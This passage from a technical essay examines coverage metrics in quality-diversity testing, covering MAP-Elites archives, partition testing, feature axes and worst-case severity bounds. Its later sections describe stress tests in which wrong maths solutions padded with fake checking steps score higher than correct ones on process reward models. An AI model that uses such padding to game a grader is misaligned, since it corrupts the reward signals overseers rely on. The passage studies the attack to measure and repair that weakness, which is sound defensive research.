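Defenders of archives can answer that MAP-Elites, besides filling cells, replaces the test in a cell whenever it finds a more severe one for that cell, so an easy test should not survive for long.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis's results allow a rough check. They compared MAP-Elites with random testing and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that searches only for severe scenarios and does not use the grid. They ran 10,000 scenarios with each method. Dividing the QD-score by the number of filled cells gives the average severity of the elites, measured here as the time the arm needed.

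| Grid | Random testing | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% filled, 6.2 s | 24.8% filled, 7.3 s | 62.8% filled, 6.4 s |
| Distance and steering noise, two bottles | 48.4% filled, 6.4 s | 38.9% filled, 7.6 s | 63.0% filled, 7.1 s |
| Distance and steering noise, three bottles | 41.9% filled, 7.2 s | 34.5% filled, 8.4 s | 57.4% filled, 7.8 s |

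In the first grid, MAP-Elites had a QD-score 2.9 times as high as random testing. It filled 2.8 times as many cells, but its average elite was only 4% more severe, so almost all of the higher score came from filling more cells. In the other two grids, its elites were 11% and 8% more severe than those from random testing. CMA-ES filled the fewest cells in those two grids but had the most severe elites in all three.

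These averages cover different cells, so they may be unfair to MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites reached cells that the other methods missed, and some of those may be so easy for the robot that even a thorough search would find only low severity. The arm works efficiently when the bottles are far apart and the user steers well, so a low severity there may be correct. A better comparison would use only cells that all the methods had filled.

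The test budget also matters. In the first grid, MAP-Elites ran about six scenarios for each cell it filled. The lander experiment allowed an average of two tests per cell in the whole grid, which leaves few chances to replace an easy test. The search can also favor severe tests only if the score shows when a test comes close to a failure. If the calculator's answers are scored only as right or wrong, all correct answers count as equally severe, and the scores don't guide the search toward dividing twice.

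The lander experiments, where MAP-Elites found more failing cells than Novelty Search, show more directly that severity helps. So the defenders are right that MAP-Elites does more than fill cells. But visited coverage doesn't reflect this advantage, since it was slightly higher for Novelty Search. The reply is a good argument for using the archive to find failures, but not for using the share of filled cells to measure testing.

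### An outside grid and a quality floor

*GoAnt* (Zhao and Sha, 2026) uses a quality-diversity search to find formulas that predict the returns of Chinese shares. It has two safeguards that testers could borrow. The search adds a new cell to its archive whenever a formula behaves differently enough from everything stored so far. If the search were rewarded for the number of occupied cells, it could therefore raise its score just by proposing strange formulas.

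Zhao and Sha prevent this with a quality floor. A cell counts only if the quality of its elite is above a fixed threshold:

coverage = number of cells whose elite has quality > q*.

The value of q* was set before the experiments, at a level that only 5% of random formulas exceed. A separate grid for comparing methods divides formulas into four families and five levels of trading activity. These 20 cells are the same for every method, so no method can score better by drawing its own boundaries.

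Zhao and Sha's results, which list the cells in each method's own archive, show why such safeguards are needed. In one experiment, they changed only the score that decides which formula a cell keeps, from predictive quality to profit after costs. On price data, the archive had 115 cells instead of 118, but the number of good, clearly different formulas fell from 34 to 11. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because "good" here means high predictive quality, which the new score no longer rewarded. A fairer comparison kept the score the same and varied how the search divided its budget. One rule for dividing it produced 88 cells and a quality-weighted yield of 38.4, while another produced 103 cells and a yield of 34.9. Each figure is an average of five runs, and Zhao and Sha advise against relying on narrow margins.

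In testing, a grid chosen by outsiders would stop the makers of a test generator from picking features or boundaries that suit their own tool. The organisers of the driving competitions already chose the grid themselves. But a search can still fill a fixed grid with easy tests, as the calculator example shows, and the features may be unrelated to the system's faults.

A quality floor excludes easy tests. If a cell in the toy lander grid counted only with a severity of at least 0.3, coverage would fall from 80% to 52%. But the excluded cells include gentle landings on the pad, where a low severity means that the policy works. A better policy would lower coverage further, and if the floor were set at the level of a failure, the figure would be failure coverage. Testers could avoid this by setting a floor for validity or realism instead of severity, but easy tests would then count again.

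Neither safeguard prevents one fault from filling many cells, and a floor doesn't rule out luck, since one in twenty random formulas passes it. Zhao and Sha check for each problem separately. They count formulas as different only if the correlation between their signals is below 0.7, and they retest the stored formulas on later market data, where the ones GoAnt found kept about two thirds of their quality. Testers can do the second check by rerunning every stored test. Limiting duplicates is harder, because they would first have to know which failures have the same cause.

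## Does a cell stand for everything inside it?

A cell counts as filled after one test, however many inputs belong to it. That makes sense only if all the inputs in a cell reveal the same faults, which is called the uniformity assumption. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander treat each of their 216 cells as a class of equivalent situations and point out that this implies the assumption. They also call the six levels on each axis arbitrary, so they had no particular reason to expect the car to behave differently on the two sides of a border between cells.

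Software testers have studied the assumption for decades in partition testing, where a tester divides all possible inputs into groups and runs at least one test from each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a group homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its inputs or fails on all of them. If every group were homogeneous, one test per group would be enough. But Weyuker and Jeng noted in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991) that this is extremely unusual.

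Hamlet and Taylor show that a perfect grouping of inputs always exists, but that it doesn't help a tester choose tests. For example, a program might read three side lengths and print the type of triangle. Two inputs belong in the same group if they have the same correct answer and the program prints the same answer for both. The program's answers within each group are then all right or all wrong. One group might contain the isosceles triangles that the program labels equilateral. But a tester can't deliberately choose a test from that group without knowing which isosceles triangles the program gets wrong, and the testing was meant to find that out. For the same reason, nobody can draw the cells of a lander grid exactly around the policy's weaknesses before knowing what they are.

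### One test per cell or ten random tests

Real cells therefore tend to mix passing and failing inputs, and it matters how often each cell fails. If a share θ of all inputs fail, the chance that n random tests include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − θ)^n.

If the tester instead runs nᵢ tests in each cell i, where a share θᵢ of the inputs fail, the chance is

1 − product over all cells i of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ.

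Suppose a grid has ten cells, the tester can afford ten tests, and only one cell contains any failures.

| | The failing cell holds 90% of inputs and fails on 20% of them | The failing cell holds 1% of inputs and always fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all inputs that fail | 18% | 1% |
| Chance of finding a failure with one test per cell | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Chance of finding a failure with ten random tests | 0.86 | 0.10 |

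In the first case, one test per cell puts only one test in the large cell, where it has a 20% chance of failing. About nine of the ten random tests land in that cell, so random testing has an 86% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.86). In the second case, ten random tests will probably all miss the small cell, while one test per cell is certain to hit it. Visited coverage with one test per cell is 100% in both cases.

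Filling cells therefore helps when failures are concentrated in cells that ordinary inputs rarely reach, but it does worse than random testing when failures are scattered through cells that ordinary inputs often reach. The results of Byun and colleagues suggested the same pattern.

The first case is unfavorable to cell coverage because it places the failures in the largest cell. Gutjahr (1999) treated the failure rates as unknown before testing and found that partition testing then compares better with random testing than earlier work had suggested. To see why in the ten-cell example, suppose that the other nine cells share the remaining 10% of inputs equally, and that each of the ten cells is equally likely to be the one that fails 20% of the time. One test per cell still has a 0.20 chance of finding a failure. Ten random tests have a 0.86 chance if the large cell is the failing one but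 only a 0.02 chance if it is a small one, for an average of 0.11. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also defends partition testing and calls some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency incorrect.

This defence depends on the words "equally likely". A cell with 90% of the inputs probably has a greater variety of them than a cell with 1%, so a tester may reasonably expect it to contain more undetected failures.

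According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are can be sure of doing at least as well as random testing only by giving each cell a number of tests proportional to the number of inputs it contains. In the first case, this means nine tests in the large cell and one in the other nine cells taken together, which raises the chance of finding a failure to 0.87, slightly above random testing. An archive with one test per cell meets this condition only if all its cells contain equally many inputs. If they do, and 10% of all inputs fail, ten tests in ten cells have a 0.65 chance of finding a failure when the failures are spread evenly, the same as random testing. The chance rises to 1.00 when the failures fill a single cell.

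Chen and colleagues describe proportional allocation as a conservative choice, not the best one. In the second case, it would give the small cell a tenth of a test, so the tester would usually miss a failure that one test per cell always finds.

Uniformity matters less for finding failures than one might expect. In one simulation, Hamlet and Taylor let the failure rates of the worst groups range from 0.2 to 1 instead of from 0.9 to 1, which made partition testing at most 22% less effective. They conclude that a few groups with very high failure rates are more useful than many nearly homogeneous ones, and suggest forming groups from whatever seems most likely to fail, such as the routines written by the least experienced programmer.

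Uniformity matters much more when the tests pass. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that if a tester runs one test in each of 100 groups and none fails, the tester can be highly confident only that the program fails on fewer than about 1 in 25 inputs. If every group were perfectly uniform, the same 100 tests would prove the program correct.

### More than one test in a cell

MAP-Elites keeps testing cells after it has filled them, so it doesn't rely on a single test per cell. In a cell that fails on 20% of its inputs, one test finds a failure with probability 0.20, five independent tests with 0.67, ten with 0.89 and 21 with 0.99. The search picks each filled cell equally often, however few inputs the cell contains. Suppose a cell holds one in every 10,000 inputs and fails on 5% of them. A thousand random tests would find one of its failures with probability 0.005, but a hundred independent tests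 inside the cell would find one with probability 0.99.

The tests in an archive aren't independent, though. A mutated digit looks much like its parent, so the search may produce many tests in one part of a cell and few in the rest. A good severity measure can more than make up for this, because each more severe elite lets the next mutation start closer to failure. Visited coverage doesn't measure either effect.

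Zohdinasab and colleagues used the repeated tests in DeepHyperion's archives to find cells where almost every input fails. They marked a cell if more than 80% of the inputs generated there failed and the lower end of a confidence interval for that share was above 65%. With their interval at the usual 95% level, a cell needs at least eight tests to qualify, and all of them must fail if there are exactly eight. By the same formula, a cell whose only test passed could still fail on up to 79% of its inputs.

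On the simulated car, they found regions of such cells when the axes were the car's position in its lane and either the variation in its steering or the sharpest curve in the road. They found none when the axes were the number of turns and the sharpest curve. They suggest that features of the driving may characterise failures better than features of the road do. Cells defined by lane position can also be fairly uniform simply because lane position nearly measures failure itself. A failure in this task means leaving the lane, so a car that drives close to the edge on average is already close to failing.

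### Do the axes measure what their names say?

A cell for "thin, left-leaning digits" is useful to a developer only if the digits in it are thin and lean left. Zohdinasab and colleagues checked this for DeepHyperion. Three of them rated 630 handwritten digits on five-level scales, and they then looked for a formula that matched each rating.

| Feature | What the formula measures | Correlation with human ratings |
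| --- | --- | --- |
| Discontinuity | Distances between consecutive sections of the digit | 0.90 |
| Boldness | Number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to the digit's pixels | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 0.05 |

They dropped smoothness, which the raters had also found hard to judge. In a pilot, pairs of raters agreed on smoothness to within one level for only 66% of the images, compared with 100% for boldness and discontinuity. The three features they chose for road shape had correlations of 0.58 to 0.66.

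Going by the squared correlations, the formulas account for 81% of the variation in the ratings for discontinuity, 45% for boldness and 18% for rotation. Coarse ratings lower these figures somewhat, because even a perfect formula can't match a five-level scale exactly. Still, DeepHyperion had its largest lead over other tools when rotation was paired with boldness, and the finding about thin, left-leaning digits depends on both.

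Cells that match human ratings poorly can still help find failures, because the classifier works on pixels and may respond more to the number of light ones than to what people call boldness. But a low correlation weakens any claim that the tests covered "all degrees of rotation". It also means that a developer who collects more left-leaning digits to repair the classifier may get digits unlike the ones that filled those cells.

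### Axes taken from a neural network

People could not define measurable features like these for ordinary photographs, so in their later work on DeepTheia, Zohdinasab and colleagues used a neural network to derive the axes. They pass each image through the network and record the long list of numbers output by one of its last layers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the two directions in which these lists vary most. These directions become the axes of a grid, with 25 divisions along each axis. The network can be the one under test or a general-purpose one such as VGG16, which was trained on photographs.

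They also measured directly how uniform the cells are. If a share p of the inputs in a cell fail, its impurity is

1 − (p² + (1 − p)²),

and the score for the whole map is the average over all filled cells. A homogeneous cell scores 0, a cell that fails on 20% of its inputs scores 0.32, and an evenly mixed cell scores 0.5. On generated digits, the axes taken from a well-trained classifier had an average impurity of 0.028. The three pairs of hand-made features scored 0.031, 0.070 and 0.083. On photographs of pizzas and teddy bears, where hand-made features weren't available for comparison, the averages ranged from 0.011 to 0.061.

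These scores are encouraging, but they make the cells look more uniform than they are. About 40% of the cells held only one input, and a cell with one input always scores 0. Without these cells, the highest average for photographs would be about 0.10 instead of 0.06. A system that rarely fails also produces uniform cells whichever axes are used. For example, with the good classifier, which reads about 99% of the standard test digits correctly, both hand-made and automatic features scored below 0.01.

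The standard test digits filled 225 of the map's 625 cells (36%) when its axes came from a good classifier, and 278 (44%) when they came from a deliberately undertrained one. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain that the undertrained network scatters similar digits over different cells, and conclude that the number of filled cells is not enough to judge a map.

The poor network's impurity of 0.196, compared with 0.004 for the good one, is less convincing evidence. A score that high requires many misread images, so the poor network must also have been the system under test, and a system that frequently fails has more mixed cells whatever the axes. But the rise in coverage from 36% to 44% does not depend on how many images the system misread. The images were the same, so better testing did not cause the rise.

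Zohdinasab and colleagues also asked people recruited online whether the cells made sense. For each question, participants saw four images from one cell and four from different cells, and chose the more cohesive group, meaning the one with more similar images. The researchers collected 80 responses, half for digits and half for photographs. In each half, 78.25% of the answers favoured the images from a single cell.

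The comparison was easy because the images in each mixed group came from cells at least nine steps apart. Images from neighbouring cells might have looked just as cohesive as images from one cell, so the study shows that images from distant cells look different, but not that the borders between cells are in the right places. It gives even less evidence that images in the same cell reveal the same fault, because a classifier can misread four similar pizzas for four different reasons, and one weakness can cause errors on images that look nothing alike.

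After Zohdinasab and colleagues retrained the digit classifier on half of the failures DeepTheia had found, it classified over 99% of the other half correctly. For photographs, the figure was 51% or 63%, depending on the axes. The digit failures came from many cells, so the high accuracy after retraining suggests they may have had only a few causes. But the researchers did not retrain on failures from one cell and test on those from another, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues had done with their clusters, so the result can't show whether the borders between cells separate different faults.

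### How the denominator moves the percentage

A percentage also needs a fixed total, and some archives don't have one. DeepHyperion's map starts with no cells and grows to include the most extreme values found so far. In Zohdinasab and colleagues' example, the first test falls in column 2 and row 3. The map then consists of that one cell, so coverage is 1 out of 1, or 100%. The second test falls in column 5 and row 1. The map now stretches from column 2 to column 5 and from row 1 to row 3, so coverage is 2 out of 12, or 17%. Adding a test has lowered coverage, which should never happen with a measure of progress.

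To compare tools, they redrew all the maps after the runs, with up to 25 divisions between the lowest and highest values that any tool had reached. They reported numbers of cells instead of percentages. This comparison is fair within one experiment, but a single extreme test can still change every tool's count. If the values on an axis run from 0 to 100, each of 25 divisions is 4 wide, and one tool's tests at 10 and 14 are in different cells. If another tool then produces a test at 200, the divisions become 8 wide and the first tool can lose a cell, because its two tests now share one.

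A tester can get higher coverage by choosing a coarser grid, but the uniformity assumption is then less plausible because the inputs within each cell are less alike. The 5,000 lander tests could in principle have filled all 2,500 cells. With 200 divisions per axis instead of 50, there would be 40,000 cells, and the same tests could fill at most 12.5% of them. If every possible input had its own cell, the assumption would be trivially true and coverage would be close to zero.

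The choice of axes has a similar effect. It changed the number of failures that Mazouni and colleagues' searches found on the walking robot, and Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues (2020) measured its effect on coverage in *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites*. They used the algorithm to suggest rooms for dungeons in computer games, and described each room by seven features, such as its symmetry and how challenging it is. Searches that used two of the features as axes covered an average of 52.4% of the space those two features define. The same searches' coverage averaged 36.5% over all seven features. Coverage measured on the axes that guided a search will therefore tend to overstate how varied the results are in other respects.

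Two systems from 2026 would make comparison harder still if testers adopted their designs, though neither does any testing itself. *Loreley* (Chen, 2026) describes a search that improves large programs. A language model turns each version of the program into a list of 1,536 numbers, and principal component analysis reduces the list to three coordinates, each with four divisions. The search recalculates the coordinates and rebuilds the archive after every four new versions. The same cell can therefore stand for different kinds of program at different times and in different runs.

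Chen also rescales each coordinate by how much the versions found so far vary. Suppose one search finds versions at 0, 1 and 2 on a coordinate, and another finds versions at 0, 100 and 200. After rescaling, both sets occupy the same three positions and fill the same number of cells, though the second is a hundred times as spread out. Rescaling is reasonable for guiding a search, and Chen calls the descriptor a search coordinate, not a perfect measure of novelty. But the resulting cell counts would be a poor basis for comparing how thoroughly two systems had been tested. DeepTheia calculates its axes only once for each network and set of images, which at least makes repeated runs comparable.

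The other system, described in *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026), has no grid. It searches for varied recommendations, such as companies to buy, each with a written reason. A language model compares each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is novel. If it is, it is added to the archive. Otherwise, it must beat its nearest neighbour to replace it. Ishida and colleagues report the size of the archive, which has no maximum, so the share filled cannot be calculated. If the model judged novelty more leniently, the same recommendations would produce a larger archive.

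### What an empty cell means

Even on a fixed grid, an empty cell may be impossible to reach or just not reached yet. On a map that shows only failures, like the one in the 2022 driving competition, a cell may also be empty because tests ran there and all passed. Such a map of the toy lander grid would leave 19 cells blank, 14 because their tests all passed and five because no test reached them.

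Sometimes a tester can prove that a cell is impossible to fill, as with arithmetic expressions that would need more digits than characters. Usually the tester has only a long search that never filled the cell, which is weak evidence that it can't be filled. In the dungeon experiments, the search explored little new territory after about 1,000 generations, even though it kept producing new rooms. Alvarez and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is picking cells at random with equal chance, as ordinary MAP-Elites does. When two features, how forgiving a room is and how few paths lead through it, were not used as axes, their searches also stayed in the upper part of the range for those features. Someone who saw only those searches might have concluded that the missing kinds of room were impossible.

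If tests ran in the cell and all passed, we also need to know how many there were, because a map of failures leaves the cell blank whether it had one test or thirty. One pass is compatible with a failure rate of up to 79%, as calculated above. Thirty independent passes lower that limit to about 11%.

### Failures that no axis separates

Some failures depend on a property that isn't on any axis. The people who rated digits for DeepHyperion considered smoothness relevant, but it is missing from the grid because nobody found a formula for it. If a classifier misread digits with sharp angles, those digits could be in any boldness and rotation cell, and a search could fill every cell without producing one. Similarly, no axis records whether a bold five has a circle in its stroke, so the same cell can contain open fives that the classifier reads correctly and closed ones that it misreads.

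Suppose that 1% of the inputs in every cell have such a property, and that the system fails on exactly those inputs. With one test in each of 25 cells, visited coverage is 100%, but the chance of finding a failure is only 22% (1 − 0.99²⁵). Twenty-five random tests chosen without the grid have the same chance, so the grid makes no difference here.

A tester who discovers the property can make it an axis, but each new axis multiplies the number of cells. With five levels per feature, the dungeon grid had 25 cells for two features and 78,125 for all seven. When Alvarez and colleagues used all seven, the average quality of the rooms fell from 0.89 to 0.78, probably because the search was spread over so many cells. The same loss in a test archive would mean milder tests.

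## What a coverage fraction can and cannot guarantee

One test doesn't settle how a system behaves on the other inputs in its cell. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) prove that finding and repairing the failures in 90% of the cells doesn't guarantee even that the worst remaining failure will be about a tenth as bad as before. They also work out what repairing a given share of cells does guarantee, and what a tester would need to know to limit the worst case.

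### A higher grade for a wrong answer

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a worked solution, usually to a maths problem, between 0 and 1 for how likely the step is to be correct. Developers use these scores to choose between several solutions from a language model, or as the reward when training one. They grade a whole solution by combining its step scores, for example by taking the mean or the lowest.

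Shihab and Afrin start with a correct solution and edit it so that its final answer is wrong. If the edited solution gets a higher grade than the original, they call it an exploit. An edit's severity is how much it raises the grade, or 0 if the grade doesn't rise.

Suppose the three steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for a mean of 0.8. An attacker changes the final answer to a wrong number, which lowers the last score to 0.4 and the mean to 0.7. The attacker then adds three fake checks of the result, and the model scores each at 0.98. The mean rises to 0.84, so the wrong solution scores 0.04 higher than the correct one. If the grade is the lowest score instead of the mean, it falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and the attack fails.

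In general, adding m steps with a mean score of a to k steps with a mean score of b changes the mean by

m/(k + m) × (a − b).

In the example, the mean rises by 3/6 × (0.98 − 0.7) = 0.14, from 0.7 to 0.84. Padding raises the mean whenever the added steps score above the existing average. It cannot raise the minimum, because the lowest-scoring step is still there.

The archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes. An edit can add a confident conclusion, pad the solution with checking steps, state the wrong result in formal mathematical language, replace the final number with a nearby one, or repeat the wrong answer several times. For each problem, MAP-Elites starts with one edit of each kind and then tries 40 mutations.

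### What a share of repaired cells does limit

After the search, a developer can retrain the model on the exploits in the archive. In their theorems, Shihab and Afrin count a cell as repaired only if someone has established an upper bound on its severity after retraining. A cell's severity is the severity of the worst possible attack in it, including attacks nobody has tried. This requirement is much stricter than visited or failure coverage, because a stored test gives only a lower bound on the cell's severity.

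Let ρ be the share of cells that meet this requirement and ε the ceiling that holds in all of them. For the other cells, U is the highest severity before the repair, and ζ is the largest amount by which the repair made any of them worse. The first theorem then gives three limits:

- average severity over all cells ≤ ρε + (1 − ρ)(U + ζ),
- share of cells with a severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ,
- highest severity in any cell ≤ the larger of ε and U + ζ.

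The proof just adds up an upper bound on each cell's contribution. The bound is ε for a share ρ of the cells and U + ζ for the rest.

Suppose a developer has repaired 20 of 25 cells, with ε = 0.02, U = 0.30 and ζ = 0.05. The average is then at most 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.086, and at most a fifth of the cells exceed 0.02. Repairing four more cells lowers the limit on the average to about 0.033. If the remaining unrepaired cell is the one with U = 0.30, and ζ is still 0.05, the worst-case limit stays at 0.35.

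In practice, U and ζ are usually unknown because they describe cells that nobody has fully examined. But no severity exceeds 1, so the developer can still say that the average severity is at most ρε + (1 − ρ), which is about 0.06 when 24 of 25 cells are repaired. The share of repaired cells therefore supports a useful claim about the average, but the same reasoning shows only that the worst case is at most 1.

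### Four cells, three of them repaired

The second result is that repairing any share of cells below 100% cannot, by itself, lower the limit on the worst cell's severity. Suppose four cells each have a severity of 0.8, and a developer repairs three of them perfectly. Those three drop to 0, but the fourth is unchanged, so the worst severity is still 0.8.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Average | Worst |
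| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the repair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After the repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Repairing 75% of the cells cut the average severity by 75% but left the worst severity at 0.8. Repairing 75% of the cells therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst severity falls by any fixed proportion. Such a guarantee would require the worst severity to be at most 0.8h for some fixed h below 1, but here it is still 0.8. The same argument works for 999 repaired cells out of 1,000.

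All four cells in this example were equally bad, so choosing different ones, whether through luck or a better search order, would not have helped the developer.

If cells differ in severity and a developer repairs most of them, chosen at random, the repairs will probably include the worst. With four cells, exactly one of them the worst, and three repaired, the chance of leaving the worst out is only 25%. That probability does not limit how bad the worst cell is. It also depends on the random choice, whereas a search tends to fill the cells that are easy to reach first. In the toy lander grid, the five empty cells are all in the two fastest rows, which also contain the two most severe failures.

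### A field of 576 cells

Shihab and Afrin illustrate the two results with an artificial 24 × 24 grid whose cell severities they knew in advance. The grid is mostly harmless, with a few smooth peaks of high severity, the highest of which reaches 1. They ran MAP-Elites with different budgets and then lowered the severity of every visited cell to 0.0167, leaving the others unchanged. The last column gives the worst-case severity that would follow from a proportional rule, (1 − ρ) + 0.0167.

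| Evaluations | Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity | Proportional rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Doubling the search budget raised coverage from 55% to 82% but did not reach the worst remaining cell. At 96% coverage, the worst remaining cell was still more than ten times as severe as the proportional rule predicts. At 99.8%, one cell remained, with a severity of 0.149. The proportional rule is a valid limit on the average in this experiment, but not on the worst case, so the last column does not show how severe the worst remaining cell could be.

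This is a check of the arithmetic, as Shihab and Afrin say. It used no neural network, and the repair worked perfectly by construction. Each cell had one fixed severity, so the rule that a more severe test replaces a milder one never applied. A search that moved towards severe regions might have reached the peaks sooner. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about other systems, but they show that the problem can occur without a specially arranged grid.

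### Every cell filled, almost no harm

The real experiments used 107 correctly solved school maths problems and two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a model from the RLHFlow project. Each model graded 4,815 edited solutions, and a solution's grade was the mean of its step scores.

| Model | Exploits | Cells with an exploit | Largest rise in the grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 44 | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0.294 |
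| RLHFlow | 645 | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0.005 |

Failure coverage ranks the models in the wrong order for most purposes because Shihab and Afrin counted any rise in the grade, however small. The RLHFlow model has an exploit in every cell, but none changes the grade by more than half a percentage point. If they had required a rise of more than 0.01, its failure coverage would have dropped from 100% to zero. On the Qwen model, the share of problems with an exploit would have fallen only from 16.8% to 15.0%. At a threshold of 0.1, the Qwen share would have been 3.7%, or four problems.

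Most of the Qwen exploits came from padding. To test whether the padding had to sound persuasive, Shihab and Afrin ran a control with filler that contained no argument. It produced 47 exploits, all from the two kinds of edit that added text. Three other kinds, which damaged the solution without lengthening it, produced none. Averaging the step scores therefore seems to be the main weakness, and it shows up in many cells. When they used the lowest step score instead, the original attacks produced one exploit rather than 44.

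The mean may also be an unfair way to summarize this model's scores. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Under Attack* that the model's developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and therefore use the lowest score as the grade. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, using the minimum did less to reduce the number of exploits. Shihab and Afrin found 41 with the mean and 19 with the minimum, although the largest rise in any cell fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

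The software failed to read the scores of a third model, from Skywork, and returned zero for every step. The model therefore appeared to have no exploits and a failure coverage of zero. Shihab and Afrin excluded this run from their results. If they had reported only the coverage, the failed measurement would have looked like evidence that the model was perfectly robust.

### Did the archive help?

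With the same budget of 45 tests per problem, random edits and a systematic run through the whole grid each found exploits in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites. A search for the highest severity alone reached 12%. In a second comparison on half of the problems, random edits tied with MAP-Elites at 40%, and the systematic run again reached 48%. These results are weak evidence about larger grids, because 45 tests are enough to try all 25 cells. But the 40% was partly a result of the search method, since other methods found exploits in cells where MAP-Elites had found none.

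Shihab and Afrin then retrained the Qwen model. They collected exploits on 53 problems, trained a small set of additional weights on them, and ran new attacks on the repaired model using the other 54 problems. To test whether the archive mattered, they repeated the repair with exploits from other sources. The table combines the runs with different random seeds.

| Source of the training exploits | Problems with an exploit afterwards | Average severity per problem |
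| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 8 of 54 | 0.0212 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2 to 4 of 54 | 0.0060–0.0092 |
| Random edits | 2 of 54 | 0.0043–0.0048 |
| Whole grid | 2 of 54 | 0.0042–0.0048 |
| Strongest attacks only | 2 of 54 | 0.0048–0.0053 |

The archive was no better than random attacks as training material, and may have been slightly worse. Training on correct solutions alone changed nothing, so the improvement came from the exploits, whichever method found them. All 20 exploits that MAP-Elites had found on the first half of the problems used checking steps as padding, so the archive had little variety to preserve. A system with several unrelated weaknesses would better test whether diversity helps with repair.

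Repair with the archive reduced the number of exploits more than it improved the worst case. The largest rise fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, still more than half its original size. An earlier repair had looked much better, reducing the number of exploits from 44 to one and leaving a largest rise of 0.0012. The two experiments used different problems and training objectives, but the contrast suggests that one unsuccessful attack does not establish an upper limit on the rise that remains possible.

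### How far away is the nearest test?

A limit on the worst case requires knowing how far an untested attack can be from a tested one, and how much the severity can change over that distance. Shihab and Afrin's third result combines the two:

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r.

The audited set is the finite list of attacks that the tester has tried on the repaired model. The audited residual, ε, is an upper bound on the severity of those attacks. The covering radius, r, is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest audited one, so every possible attack lies within r of one the tester has tried.

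L is the Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply the severity can change. If d(x, y) is the distance between attacks x and y, the Lipschitz condition is

|severity of x − severity of y| ≤ L × d(x, y) for every pair x and y.

The bound holds because every attack has an audited neighbour within distance r. The neighbour's severity is at most ε, and severity can rise by at most L × r between the two, so the attack's severity is at most ε + L × r.

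Suppose the possible attacks lie on a line from 0 to 10, with L = 0.05 and ε = 0.02. If we audit the five attacks at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, every possible attack is within 1 of an audited one, so the worst severity is at most 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.07. If we instead audit the five attacks at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, the attack at 10 is 8.6 from the nearest audited one, and the limit rises to 0.02 + 0.05 × 8.6 = 0.45.

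The idea is older than quality-diversity testing. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) combined a grid of tests with a Lipschitz constant to guarantee a result for the inputs between the tested points. Safety engineers call the covering radius "dispersion". According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be overly conservative.

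### The certificate that stays at 0.48

Shihab and Afrin put numbers from the Qwen model into the formula. They defined the distance between two cells as 1 if the kinds of edit differ, plus a quarter for each step of difference in size. For L, they used 0.46, the largest change in severity per unit of distance that they observed. They assumed that the repair had brought every audited cell down to 0.02.

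| Audited cells | Covering radius | Resulting limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.02 + 0.46 × 0 = 0.02 |

Filling 20 cells instead of 5 quadruples the coverage but leaves the limit unchanged. A limit of 0.48 is also of little use, because the largest rise the search had found before any repair was 0.294.

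The radius stays at 1 because they added the most severe cells first, and even the first 20 left out one kind of edit entirely. Every cell of that kind is at least 1 away from any audited cell. If they had instead audited five cells, the middle size of each kind of edit, every cell would have been within two steps in size of an audited one, so the radius would have been 0.5 and the limit 0.25. Ten well-placed cells, two for each kind, would have lowered the radius to 0.25 and the limit to about 0.14. So the limit can improve before all 25 cells are audited, but only if the tester spreads the audits out, which the percentage of audited cells doesn't show.

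Shihab and Afrin call these figures diagnostics and stress that they are not certified limits. L is the steepest change they observed, and the true maximum may be higher. They assigned a severity of zero to cells where the search found no exploit. The 0.02 was also an assumption, and the new attacks in the later repair experiment reached 0.177 or more.

A deeper problem is that the distance between cells ignores which maths problem an edit belongs to. Two edits of the same kind and size have a distance of zero even if they belong to different problems. The Lipschitz condition then requires them to have the same severity, which is a stricter form of the uniformity assumption. But only 18 of the 107 problems had any exploit, although the search used the same kinds of edit on all of them, so no value of L can make the condition true for this distance. A valid distance would have to compare complete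 attacks, including the maths problem and the wording. A radius of zero over 25 cells doesn't show how well the search covered that much larger space.

### Can anyone supply L and r?

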